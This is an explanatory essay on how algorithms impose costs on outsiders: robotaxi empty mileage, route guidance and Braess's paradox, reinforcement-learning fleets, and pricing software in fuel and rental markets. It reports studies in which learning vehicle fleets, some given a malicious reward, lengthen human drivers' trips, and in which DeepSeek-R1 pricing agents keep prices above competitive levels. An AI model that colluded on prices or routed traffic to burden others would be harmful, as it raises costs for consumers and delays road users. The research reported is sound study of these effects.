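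Dividing miles by trips gives an average of 6.26 miles per trip. The cars carried a passenger for about 3.35 of those miles and drove empty for about 2.9. The empty miles total about 40 million.

The service became more efficient as it grew. Cars had a passenger aboard for only 36% of miles in the first month, but for between 55% and 57% since mid-2025. Empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 to about 2.8 by the end of 2025. Driving to pickups slowly became a smaller share of the total, as the square-root rule predicts when a larger fleet has more idle cars near each rider. The average gap between trips also shortened to 18 minutes, compared with 28.6 minutes over the whole period.

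Waiting and repositioning miles showed no such trend, and their share of the total kept fluctuating. One likely reason is that a bigger fleet doesn't remove imbalances in where people travel. If many riders leave downtown in the evening and few travel into it, cars have to return empty whether the fleet has 100 cars or 1,000.

Some of the improvement in the passenger share came from longer rides, which raise the share without reducing the number of empty miles. The reported figures imply that the average ride grew from about 2.9 miles to 3.6, and Abdelhalim attributes the recent growth to suburban expansion and freeway service. If the average had stayed at 2.9 miles, the drop in empty miles per trip would have raised the passenger share to only about 51%.

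Total empty mileage rose anyway, because trips and miles both grew by an average of 15% a month. The share of miles driven without a rider may also have risen again. Hubbard's figure for the third quarter of 2026 was 47.9%, compared with 43% to 45% in late 2025. If the two figures count the same things, Waymo drove about 16 million empty miles in California that quarter.

### How robotaxis compare with taxis and ride-hail

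Alejandro Henao, a doctoral student in Denver, drove for Uber and Lyft for 14 weeks in 2016, giving 416 rides and recording every mile. *Impacts of Ridesourcing on VMT, Parking Demand, Transportation Equity, and Travel Behavior* (Henao, Marshall and Janson, 2019) reported that 40.8% of the 4,951 miles were empty. The drive home at the end of each shift accounted for 15.8 percentage points of that. Without it, Henao drove 42 empty miles for every 100 with a passenger. Waymo averaged 87 over its first 29 months.

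| Service | Miles without a passenger | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo in California, 2023–2025 (Abdelhalim) | 46% | Waiting, repositioning and pickups |
| One Uber and Lyft driver in Denver, 2016 (Henao and colleagues) | 30% | The same, without the drive home |
| The same driver | 41% | Including the drive home |
| UberX in Los Angeles and Seattle | 36–45% | Miles with the app on |
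| Taxis in Los Angeles and Seattle | 59–61% | Miles without a fare |

The figures for UberX and taxis come from the economists Judd Cramer and Alan Krueger, as cited by Henao and colleagues. California's air regulator, using data that ride-hail companies had to supply, put the companies' statewide empty share at just under 40%. Waymo's empty share is therefore lower than that of those taxis but somewhat higher than most of the ride-hail estimates.

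The Denver figure is a low benchmark. Henao tried to park as soon as each ride ended, refused pickups more than 15 miles away, and could choose between two companies' requests. Drivers with other habits would probably have driven farther without a passenger. The comparison favors Waymo in one respect, because ride-hail drivers served whole metropolitan areas while Waymo limited its service to chosen zones.

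Whether a service adds traffic depends on both its empty miles and how its passengers would otherwise have travelled. Of the passengers Henao surveyed, about 34% would have walked, cycled or taken public transport, and 12% would not have made the trip. Henao and colleagues estimated that ride-hailing increased the miles driven for the surveyed trips by 83.5%, compared with 40% for passengers who would have driven alone. Bruce Schaller, a transport consultant, estimated larger increases for ride-hail users in other cities, at 97% in Chicago, 114% in New York and 118% in San Francisco (Brasuell, 2021, *Ride-Hailing Drastically Increases Vehicle Miles Traveled*).

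Gregory Erhardt and colleagues examined the effect on other road users in a 2019 study of San Francisco. Based on measured speeds, weekday vehicle hours lost to delay rose by 62% between 2010 and 2016. Using a model, they estimated that the rise would have been 22% without ride-hailing, from causes such as growth in population and jobs. The gap between the two figures also includes the effects of occupied trips and of cars stopping in traffic lanes to pick up or drop off passengers, so it can't be attributed to empty miles alone. Still, it is good evidence that a large fleet of hired cars can slow a city's traffic.

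### Forecasts of added mileage

No one has yet measured how much robotaxis add to a whole city's driving. Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly, civil engineers at the University of Texas at Arlington, combined 195 estimates from 26 articles on self-driving cars in general and found an average forecast increase of 5.95% in vehicle miles (Nordqvist, 2026, *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*). The average was about 5.3% for shared vehicles and 6.9% for unshared ones (Lopez, 2026, *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*).

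These averages summarize predictions, and adding more predictions would not turn them into measurements. Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, objects that most of the studies behind them are simulations or rely on travel surveys from before ride-hailing was common. Many also assume that self-driving makes car travel cheaper or less tiring, which more or less guarantees that they predict more travel. Riggs points instead to the fall in Waymo's empty share, from about 63% to 44%.

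Riggs is right about the kind of evidence, but the fall in Waymo's empty share doesn't settle the question either. A fleet can drive fewer empty miles per trip while drawing more people away from buses. The forecasts also disagree. A study led by Southern Methodist University, reported in the Dallas Observer, suggested that driverless cars could relieve congestion in Dallas.

Open Plans and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College published a more specific forecast in July 2026. They calculated that Waymo in California drives 1.71 miles for every mile with a passenger, while Uber, Lyft and similar services in New York drive 1.49. Per passenger mile, Waymo's total mileage is therefore 14.8% higher, and its empty mileage is 45% higher (0.71 miles compared with 0.49). Kuntzman (2026), in *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic*, mistakenly describes the 14.8% as the difference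 in empty driving.

If 2,000 robotaxis arrived in New York and displaced no existing taxi trips, they are forecast to add 293,800 vehicle miles a day, or 147 miles per car, including the miles with passengers. If each robotaxi trip replaced an Uber or Lyft trip instead, the same ratios imply an increase of only about 38,000 miles. The first figure is almost eight times the second, so the increase depends far more on which trips robotaxis replace than on the difference in efficiency.

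Parking adds another uncertainty. The forecast assumes that empty mileage rises by 1.5% for each percentage-point drop in the share of waiting time that cars spend parked. On that assumption, Waymo's cars would drive 37% more empty miles if they could park for only 33% of their waiting time instead of 58%. New York has less free curb space than California, so an increase there is plausible, but its size is a guess until somebody operates a fleet in the city.

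### Don't operators already want fewer empty miles?

Ethan Teicher, a Waymo spokesman, told Kuntzman that the company's empty driving in California was falling as it used its fleet more efficiently. He also objected that Waymo would never replace New York's whole taxi fleet, since it had about 3,500 cars nationwide and the city had more than 100,000 for-hire drivers. Waymo has good reason to reduce empty miles because it owns its cars and pays for every mile they drive empty. It also wants its cars to be able to wait at the curb, and research on San Francisco supports the claim that this reduces empty driving.

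Even if all of that is true, there can still be too much empty driving. By Millard-Ball's figures, an electric car costs its operator about 21 cents a mile. Suppose each mile also costs other people $1 in delay, as in the earlier example of circling. If an empty mile brings in only 10 cents, the operator loses money on it and will want better software to avoid it. A mile worth $3 because it saves a rider a long wait is worth driving, even though other people bear part of the cost.

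The trouble is with a mile worth, say, 60 cents. The operator gains 39 cents by driving it, and everyone else loses a dollar. From the operator's point of view this mile isn't waste at all, so no amount of ordinary efficiency work will remove it. Better forecasts of demand could even create more such miles, by making it profitable to reposition a car that would otherwise have stayed parked. (Any benefit to riders beyond their fares would count in the mile's favor.)

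Short waits require some empty driving, but that doesn't justify the amount an operator chooses. An empty car delays the traffic behind it just as much as a car with a passenger does, but it isn't taking anyone where they want to go.

Nobody outside the companies can say how many of Waymo's 2.9 empty miles per trip are mistakes, how many are worth their full cost, and how many are profitable only because other people bear part of the cost. The answer depends on where and when the cars drive those miles, which statewide monthly totals don't show. An empty mile on a wide, quiet street at four in the morning costs other people almost nothing, while one downtown at rush hour may cost them several dollars.

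## How route guidance moves congestion around

The cost a car imposes on other people depends on which streets it uses and when, and navigation services influence both for many drivers. Google Maps has more than 2 billion monthly users, and Gaode Map had 730 million in China as of 2022, according to *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023). A navigation service's external costs come from where it sends cars that are already on the road, since it adds few if any cars itself, unlike a robotaxi fleet.

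### How an app chooses a route

A navigation service divides the road network into short segments and estimates how long each one takes to drive. It works out current speeds from the phones of people using the app. Those speeds may change before a driver reaches a segment half an hour away, so the service also forecasts them, which it can do using past traffic at the same hour. It adds up the expected times along each plausible route and recommends the fastest.

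Google researchers simulated a simplified version of this process in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021). They got a set of plausible routes for each trip from Google Maps. Every ten minutes they recorded the simulated travel time on each road segment, and each departing car took the route that was fastest according to the latest record.

Apps can also change a route during the trip. In *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (Chan, Kuncheria and Macfarlane, 2022), a simulated car checks its route at most once every five minutes. If congestion has added enough delay to the rest of the trip, the system looks for a faster route. The car switches only if the new route saves more than two minutes and more than 20% of the remaining time, so with 30 minutes left, the new route has to save more than six.

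Neither procedure counts the delay a user causes others. Most navigation apps minimize one driver's travel time regardless of street capacity, safety or other drivers' routes, according to *Reducing urban traffic congestion due to localized routing decisions* (2020). The companies keep the details of their algorithms private, so this description is partly an assumption.

### Why better information leads to the user equilibrium

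In the version of Pigou's roads described earlier, the long road takes an hour and the narrow one takes 2x hours when a share x of drivers use it. At the user equilibrium, half the drivers use each road and every trip takes an hour. At the system optimum, only a quarter use the narrow road and the average trip takes 52.5 minutes.

Suppose that nobody has an app and many drivers don't know about the narrow road, so only 40% take it. It takes 48 minutes, and the average trip over both roads is about 55. An app then correctly tells everyone that the narrow road is 12 minutes faster. Drivers switch until half of them use it and it also takes an hour. The average trip has risen from about 55 minutes to 60, and no driver has a shorter trip than before.

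Now suppose drivers know about the narrow road but underestimate its queue, so 60% take it. The narrow road then takes 72 minutes, and the average trip takes about 67. The same app moves some drivers to the long road, which brings the average down to 60. Accurate information moves traffic toward the user equilibrium from either side, so its effect on total travel time depends on what drivers would have done without it.

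*Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) also predicts that real-time navigation will leave traffic closer to the inefficient equilibrium than to the system optimum. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) describes the same process on a freeway and the streets beside it. Without apps, most drivers stay on the jammed freeway while the nearby streets stay fast. As more drivers use apps, they fill those streets.

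Giving many users the same advice can also make traffic overshoot. If every driver sees the 48-minute estimate and acts on it before the next update, they all take the narrow road and spend two hours on it. The next update then sends everyone to the long road. More frequent updates, or forecasts that account for the app's own advice, can reduce these swings, but they bring traffic only to the user equilibrium. The swings may be mild in practice because drivers don't all set off at once. In the simulation by Chan and colleagues, less frequent updates had little effect on total delay.

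Getting drivers to follow system-optimal routes is harder than computing them. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* explains that a procedure for finding the user equilibrium can also find the system optimum after easy modifications to the network. These modifications amount to replacing each road's travel time t(x) with its social marginal cost, t(x) + x t′(x). But a navigation app that recommended the system-optimal routes would give some users slower trips, and those users could ignore it or switch to a competitor.

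### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make everyone's trip longer. In a simple example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either town A or town B. The road from Start to A takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and the road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. On the other route, the road from Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the road from B to End takes T/100 minutes. Drivers split evenly between the two routes, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

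Now a shortcut opens from A to B that takes almost no time. The first driver to go from Start to A to B to End needs only about 40 minutes, so others follow. Once all 4,000 do the same, each of the two congestible roads takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. No driver can save time by switching back, because either old route would now take 85. Everyone would save 15 minutes if the shortcut closed.

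An app can have the same effect without any construction if it reveals a shortcut that few drivers knew. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (2016) gives conditions under which the drivers who receive the extra information have longer trips as a result. In Braess's example, the outcome depends on how many drivers know the shortcut. The table assumes that every driver who knows the shortcut takes it and that the others split evenly between the old routes.

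| Drivers who know the shortcut | Their trip (minutes) | Other drivers' trip (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| 500 | 45.0 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| 2,000 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80.0 | – | 80.0 |

People who complain that an app has made traffic worse may mean different things. They may mean that total delay has risen, which in this example happens only when more than 1,000 drivers know the shortcut. They may also mean that delay has shifted from one group to another. With 500 informed drivers, the average trip takes slightly less time than before, but the other 3,500 drivers' trips each take two and a half minutes longer.

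The third is traffic on residential streets. If the shortcut runs past homes, the residents get 500 extra cars even though total delay has fallen. Travel time doesn't include harms such as noise and danger to children, so a study that finds guidance saves time overall doesn't show that it does no harm.

### What guidance is compared with

Three large simulations of route guidance in real cities produced conflicting results, largely because they used different assumptions about drivers without guidance.

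Arora and colleagues simulated a December day in 2020 in Salt Lake City. In the baseline, cars followed routes derived from Google users' location histories. The researchers then gave randomly chosen cars the fastest route at departure and left the others on their original routes. The number of guided cars matched the number of real requests for Google Maps navigation. On average, guidance cut these cars' travel time by 6.5% and their carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7%. Guided cars whose route changed saved 12.5% of their travel time.

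This is decent evidence that guidance helps the people who use it. The estimate may be low, since some baseline drivers were probably already using navigation and traffic was light during the pandemic. But the study reported savings only for guided cars, so we can't tell from it whether total delay fell. In Braess's example with 2,000 informed drivers, the same method would record a saving of five minutes for each of them, even though the average trip for all drivers gets two and a half minutes longer.

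In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) raised the share of guided drivers from 0 to 100% in simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome. The simulations used real recommendations from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. Unguided drivers took the route that seemed fastest after the expected time on each road segment was multiplied by a random number between 1 and 5.

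When all drivers followed route guidance in heavy traffic, they used 12–14% fewer distinct road segments in Florence, 4–7% fewer in Milan and 10–14% fewer in Rome than without guidance. Emissions fell at first as more drivers followed the advice, but the benefit usually leveled off or shrank once adoption passed a threshold, often between 60% and 80%. In Rome, the thresholds were as low as 20%, and four of the six services eventually raised emissions 0.5–9% above the level without guidance. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions by 19–22% when everyone used them.

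Concentrating traffic on fewer roads isn't harmful in itself. When Cornacchia and colleagues simulated a simple grid where all drivers made the same trip, emissions kept falling as routes converged. The benefit leveled off only when the simulation included a second stream of traffic that crossed the first.

The baseline also exaggerates the loss of variety, because random errors scatter drivers over many streets. The simulated services based their advice on typical traffic, so they could not steer anyone away from a jam that their own users had caused. A live service could, and would probably spread drivers out more. A threshold is plausible, and Braess's example also has one, but the exact level in the simulation is weak evidence about a real city.

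Chan and colleagues simulated a day of 19 million trips in the San Francisco Bay Area. Their unguided drivers took the route that would be fastest on empty roads and stuck to it however bad the traffic became, so guidance looks very good by comparison. Total delay fell as the share of drivers who could reroute rose, though the gains diminished above 70%. When everyone could reroute, only about 2% of trips changed route, and those trips took an average of 35 minutes instead of 51. The full user equilibrium would have had about half as much delay as when everyone could reroute, so moving closer to it was an improvement in this model.

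| Simulation | What drivers do without guidance | Main effect of guidance | Where traffic moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Lake City (Arora and colleagues) | Follow routes recorded by phones | Guided cars save 6.5% of their time | Not reported |
| Florence, Milan and Rome (Cornacchia and colleagues) | Choose fast routes with random errors | Emissions fall, then level off or rise | Onto main roads |
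| Bay Area (Chan and colleagues) | Ignore congestion | Total delay falls | Onto local streets |

The two simulations that tracked where traffic went found that guidance moved it in opposite directions. In the Italian cities, guidance moved traffic onto major roads, which make up about 6% of the network. As adoption rose from zero to 100%, these roads' share of emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence and from 10% to 26% in Milan. In the Bay Area, guidance moved cars from highways and main roads onto neighborhood streets. Much of this difference comes from how the simulations modeled drivers without guidance. In the Italian simulation, these drivers make random errors and wander onto small streets, so guidance brings them back to the main roads. In the Bay Area simulation, they ignore congestion and stay on the main roads until guidance moves them off. Real drivers probably do some of both.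 The Bay Area simulation matched measured traffic best when 60% of trips could reroute.

The added traffic on Bay Area neighborhood streets was mostly light. About 7,000 kilometers of local roads carried more cars in the morning peak, and three quarters of that length gained fewer than six cars. However, 110 kilometers of local roads became congested, which an average over the whole region would not show.

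Such streets exist outside simulations too. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, a 2025 version of the Italian study by Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, describes a case in Leonia, New Jersey. In 2017, apps repeatedly sent drivers from jammed highways through the town's narrow streets, and residents could not get out of their driveways. In October 2024, drivers following Google Maps around highway queues in an Italian mountain area jammed the local villages. These cases don't establish how common the problem is, but they help explain why a town might want to close streets to through traffic.

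One possible remedy is to add some randomness to the suggested routes, which helped reduce their collective effect on emissions in simulations by Nanni and Pappalardo (*Navigation services and urban sustainability*, 2023). All of these results come from models, whereas Google ran an experiment on real roads in ten cities.

### Fleets that learn their own routes

A robotaxi operator can route its cars without having to persuade drivers. It could let the cars find good routes by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and gradually favors those that earn a higher reward. Researchers at Jagiellonian University in Kraków have simulated how this might affect other drivers.

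Their experiments begin with only human drivers. Each simulated day, every driver makes the same trip, chooses one of a few routes and remembers how long the trip took. In one version, a driver's new estimate for a route is 80% of the old estimate plus 20% of the latest travel time. A driver who expected 10 minutes and needed 15 will expect 11 next time. After a few hundred days or more, most drivers have settled into habits.

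The researchers then replace some drivers with learning vehicles that make the same trips and handle the same way, so any change in traffic comes from route choice. The remaining human drivers usually keep their habits while the vehicles train, but in some experiments the humans later start adapting again.

*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 22 drivers and two routes. Drivers on the shorter route have to give way to those on the longer one. The average trip takes 53 seconds if everyone takes the shorter route and 66 seconds if everyone takes the longer one. In both cases, no driver gains by switching. In the second case, this is presumably because a lone driver on the shorter route would have to wait for all the others.

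A single learning vehicle quickly found the best route. When ten vehicles learned at the same time, each trying to shorten its own trip, five of the seven algorithms failed to settle on a route. Each vehicle was learning about traffic that the other nine kept changing. Starting from the good pattern, the average trip under those five algorithms rose from 53 seconds to between 67 and 72, and human drivers were delayed about as much as the fleet.

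The harm to humans depended on the starting point. When everyone began on the longer route, the same five algorithms slowed the fleet's own cars but made human trips slightly faster. The two algorithms that had settled successfully did so again, but when humans could change their habits too, traffic drifted from the good pattern toward the bad one, and average trips took 70 to 72 seconds.

Training was also very slow, with experiments running for 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years of daily commuting. An operator would prefer to train its cars in a simulator or calculate routes without reinforcement learning. Psarou and colleagues reply that no current simulator reproduces human route choice well enough, so some of the learning would have to happen on real streets. That is a fair warning about one way of training a fleet, but a 22-car experiment can't show how likely an operator is to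 use it.

The difficulty extends beyond toy networks. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 29 real road networks and reports that leading algorithms rarely did better than the human drivers they replaced, despite long and costly training.

A fleet that learns successfully can still shift delay onto others. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small Hungarian town, and replaced 377 of them with autonomous vehicles. They trained the vehicles with several rewards and compared travel times before the replacement and after everyone had adapted.

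| What each fleet car learns to do | Fleet cars' travel time | Human drivers' travel time | Everyone's travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten its own trip (selfish) | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Shorten its own trip and the average trip equally (social) | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Lengthen humans' trips (malicious) | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |
| Shorten the average trip only (altruistic) | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |

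The selfish fleet reduced total travel time by crowding onto the best routes, but this pushed some people onto worse ones, and human drivers lost a little time on average. That average comes from only three runs, and the loss varied a lot between parts of Csömör. The malicious fleet hurt itself far more than it hurt anyone else, so an operator would have little reason to copy it there.

On some road networks, a fleet may be able to delay human drivers without lengthening its own trips. In *RouteRL*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) replaced 40 of 100 drivers with malicious vehicles in a test on part of Cologne, which lengthened human trips and shortened the fleet's. The effect of a fleet's strategy therefore depends on the roads as well as on what the fleet is rewarded for. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Social impact of CAVs*, using a model with two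 routes in which a coordinated fleet could either benefit human drivers or systematically disadvantage them.

In Csömör, the altruistic cars, whose only goal was to shorten the average trip, made it 7% longer. The social fleet, which gave that goal half the weight, left human drivers almost exactly as badly off as the selfish fleet did. A likely reason is that one car's choice barely changes an average over many cars, so the car can't learn from that average whether its choice helped. Rewarding each car for its own effect on others is one way to give it a clearer signal.

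## How pricing algorithms raise prices beyond their users

A fleet that crowds onto the best routes delays other drivers by taking up road space. Pricing software affects outsiders through the market instead. If a landlord raises the rent on a program's recommendation, tenants across the street may also pay more, even though their landlord has never used the program.

### Four ways software can raise a price

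The most benign mechanism is a quicker response to demand. A landlord who seldom reviews rents keeps them too low in a boom and too high in a slump. Pricing software raises rents earlier in the boom and cuts them earlier in the slump, and the cuts fill apartments that would otherwise have stood empty. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, treat this as a gain in efficiency.

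Software can also pool data that competitors would normally keep to themselves, such as the rents on signed leases. This might only improve each landlord's forecasts, but it becomes a problem if the program recommends the rents that are best for its customers as a group. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a typical building in the ten US cities they studied loses about 3.3% of its demand if it raises its rent by 1%, because renters can choose a similar building nearby. If all the apartment buildings in the data raise rents by 1% together, they lose only about 1.3%. The smaller the predicted loss of demand, the higher the rent a program will recommend. RealPage, the company that dominates this market, hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to tell whether its software optimizes rents for each landlord separately or for all its customers together.

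Shared data can raise prices even if each firm's algorithm is optimized only for that firm's profit. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) proves that in its model, consumers are always worse off when competing firms' algorithms are more correlated, which can happen when the firms share training data.

Pricing algorithms that share no information may still learn by trial and error to keep prices high. Firms that don't use the software may then raise their own prices in response to their competitors' higher prices.

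### A competitor without the software

Suppose three firms, A, B and C, have no costs, and each sells

10 − 3 × (its own price) + (the sum of the other two prices)

units. A firm that maximizes its own profit charges (10 + the sum of the other two prices) / 6. If all three do this, they all charge $2.50.

Now A and B install a program that maximizes their combined profit. When A raises its price, some of its customers go to B, and the program counts those sales as a gain. If C still charged $2.50, the program would set both prices at about $3.13. But C gains customers from A and B, so it can profitably charge more. That lets A and B raise their prices a little more, and prices settle at $3.18 for A and B and $2.73 for C.

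| | All three compete | A and B set prices jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Price at A and B | $2.50 | $3.18 |
| Price at C | $2.50 | $2.73 |
| Units sold by A and B (each) | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Units sold by C | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Profit of A and B (each) | $18.75 | $20.25 |
| Profit of C | $18.75 | $22.31 |

C's customers pay 9% more, although C uses no software and has agreed to nothing. C also gains the most, like the drivers outside the fleet on Pigou's roads. (If all three firms set prices jointly, they would charge $5.)

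There is some evidence of this effect in real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Alexander MacKay and Zach Brown that when only some sellers adopt faster pricing technology, all sellers' prices rise.

### When a higher price is a social loss

In the example, buyers lose $11.23 from paying higher prices and buying less. Of that, $6.56 is a transfer to the three sellers. The remaining $4.67 is a social loss, mostly because buyers buy 1.6 fewer units, which cost nothing to make and would have been worth something to them.

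Only the social loss from higher rents resembles congestion. An extra $25 in rent goes to the landlord, whereas nobody gains the ten minutes a driver loses in a queue. If the same people stay in every apartment, a higher rent only moves money from tenants to landlords. That may still be unfair, and Korinek and Balwit count such effects when they ask whether a system is socially aligned. But adding the whole rent increase to the losses from traffic delays would count a transfer as a social loss.

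A higher price causes a social loss when an apartment stands empty although somebody would have paid more than it costs to let, or when a person gives up a trip that was worth more than it cost to provide. The household that would have rented the apartment may still find a home elsewhere. In Calder-Wang and Kim's model, everyone who leaves one building rents somewhere else, and 79% of them go to housing outside the large, professionally managed buildings in the data. These people are worse off because their new home suits them less well, perhaps with a longer commute. The model leaves out people who move in with relatives or leave the city.

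### Programs that learn to charge more

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could arrive at high prices without communicating. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) describes how their programs worked. Two simulated firms each chose among 15 prices, using a method called Q-learning. Each firm's program kept a table of 3,375 entries, which estimated the long-run profit from each of the 15 prices after each of the 225 possible combinations of the two firms' last prices. The program sometimes tried a random price and otherwise chose the one with the best estimate, then adjusted that entry slightly based on the profit it made.

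The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied settled on prices above the competitive level. When one program undercut the other, the other retaliated, so the researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, much as a cartel does. But learning took about a million periods, or about 114 years if prices change once an hour.

Frick tested a more modern algorithm that learns about many similar prices at once instead of updating one entry at a time. It could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or just under six years if prices change hourly. In 36% of simulations, the programs had also learned to punish a one-period price cut enough to make it unprofitable.

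*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) gives reason to doubt that punishment keeps prices up. It repeated the 2020 experiment and confirmed that a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the best possible strategy for undercutting each trained program, which the study calculated, raised profit by 17.5% on average. The programs kept prices high because they never tried that strategy. When the study paired programs from separate training runs and stopped them from learning further, coordination fell by 80%. Frick's 36% figure is also based on one-period price cuts, so the same objection may apply.

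The cause of high prices in a simulation affects how likely they are to occur outside it. If high prices depend on two programs having trained together, replacing one of them might bring prices down. But if programs can keep prices high without retaliating against a rival's price cuts, fairly crude software could cause the problem. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies simple programs that estimate demand with a flawed model and then choose the price that looks best.

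Language models can also keep prices high. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices for competing sellers. Two copies told to maximize long-run profit charged 22% above the competitive price. The gap shrank to 10% when one seller maximized only short-run profit, and to 7% when one had less data on its competitor's past prices. With three sellers it rose to 36%, but it fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's pricing.

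These experiments suggest that high prices are most likely when a few similar programs compete with one another for a long time. All of them took place in simulated markets with a handful of sellers and no new competitors.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on competing pricing programs in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but stations didn't announce when they adopted it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They tracked how often a station changed its price and how quickly it reacted to competitors, crude oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, and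 most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopted the software might have been heading for higher profits anyway. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a stand-in for encouragement from the brand's headquarters, which doesn't depend on conditions at any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. Stations with no local competitor saw no such increase, which suggests that the software weakened competition instead of just improving forecasts.

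In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted a pricing algorithm. Estimates of that rise vary between versions of the study, but about a third is a fair summary. In a 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues reported 28% for two-station markets. For markets with two or three stations, Clark and Ershov reported almost 40%, and the marketing research institute MSI (2024) gave 30% when announcing a talk by Ershov.

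Once every station in a market had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. A station that expects an immediate response has little to gain from cutting its price, so the software may have discouraged undercutting. However, the researchers couldn't see the software or tell whether neighboring stations used the same product.

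The German results give less support to the idea that outsiders follow prices up. In the three-firm example, joint pricing by two firms raised all three prices, but in Germany two adopters out of three had no clear effect on margins. This is possibly because petrol is much the same at every pump, so a single cheap station can take a lot of customers from the other two. Where margins did rise, most of the increase was probably a transfer from drivers to stations, because drivers have to fill up somewhere, at least in the short run.

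### Rent software in American cities

Calder-Wang and Kim studied 37,216 apartment buildings with 7.2 million units in 50 US metropolitan areas, using yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. They used archived conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used pricing software and when they started. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used it, and so did all of the 20 largest management companies. Almost all of them used either RealPage's YieldStar or a competing program, Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017.

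During the 2008–2010 recession, buildings that used the software had lower rents and fewer empty units than similar buildings without it. In the recovery, they had higher rents and more empty units. The recession result is good evidence that the software made rents more responsive to market conditions. The higher rents in the recovery could reflect either this responsiveness or coordination.

Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighborhoods to test whether the software only helps landlords respond to demand or also leads them to set rents as a group. If it only helps them respond to demand, rents and occupancy should move together as more buildings adopt it. Instead, buildings with the software charged higher rents and had lower occupancy where more of their neighbors used the same program. We would expect this if users were setting rents as a group, but it could also happen if costs rose in the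 neighborhoods where the software spread, so the comparison alone can't prove coordination.

Their more formal test compares two accounts of how landlords who use the software set rents. In one, each landlord maximizes its own profit, and in the other, users of the same program maximize their joint profit. A rent equals the cost of supplying the apartment plus a markup. Nobody outside the company sees the cost, but researchers can use estimated demand to calculate the markup a landlord would choose under each account. For the same rent, maximizing joint profit implies a larger markup, and therefore a lower cost, than maximizing individual profit.

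Some facts about a market, such as how many similar buildings compete nearby, should affect markups but not costs. If an assumption about how landlords set rents is correct, the costs it implies shouldn't vary with those facts. Calder-Wang and Kim found that joint pricing did better on this test than independent pricing in ten cities from 2009 to 2017. The test statistic was 2.93 for RealPage's users and 2.67 for LRO's, both above the 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. They found no significant evidence that users of one program coordinated with users of the other.

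The result depends on the model of demand and costs being reasonable, and it can't show how joint pricing came about. RealPage might have designed its software to price jointly, or the software might have underestimated how readily renters switch buildings. The test doesn't establish that anyone agreed to fix prices, and RealPage settled a federal lawsuit in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing.

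### $25, $53 or $70 a month

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $24.90 per apartment per month to markups in 2019 if YieldStar and LRO users formed two separate groups, and $53.10 if all customers of the merged company priced jointly. A larger group faces fewer outside competitors, so it can charge more. Their February 2026 paper includes both estimates but puts the extra markup at $25, while their slides for a conference that month give $53.

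The evidence favors the $25 estimate. RealPage said that the two programs didn't have access to each other's databases, and the purchase of LRO had no detectable effect on rents in the following year. The test for full coordination among all the merged company's customers in 2018 and 2019 gave a statistic of 1.48, which isn't significant. Even the $25 estimate assumes that the coordination found within each program up to 2017 continued in 2019.

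In 2024, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated a higher figure of $70 a month, or 4% of rent, for a national total of $3.8 billion in 2023. It assumed that landlords coordinated, citing Calder-Wang and Kim's earlier work, and did not test this itself.

| Estimate | Extra rent per month | Year | Who prices jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim's paper | $25 | 2019 | Users of the same program |
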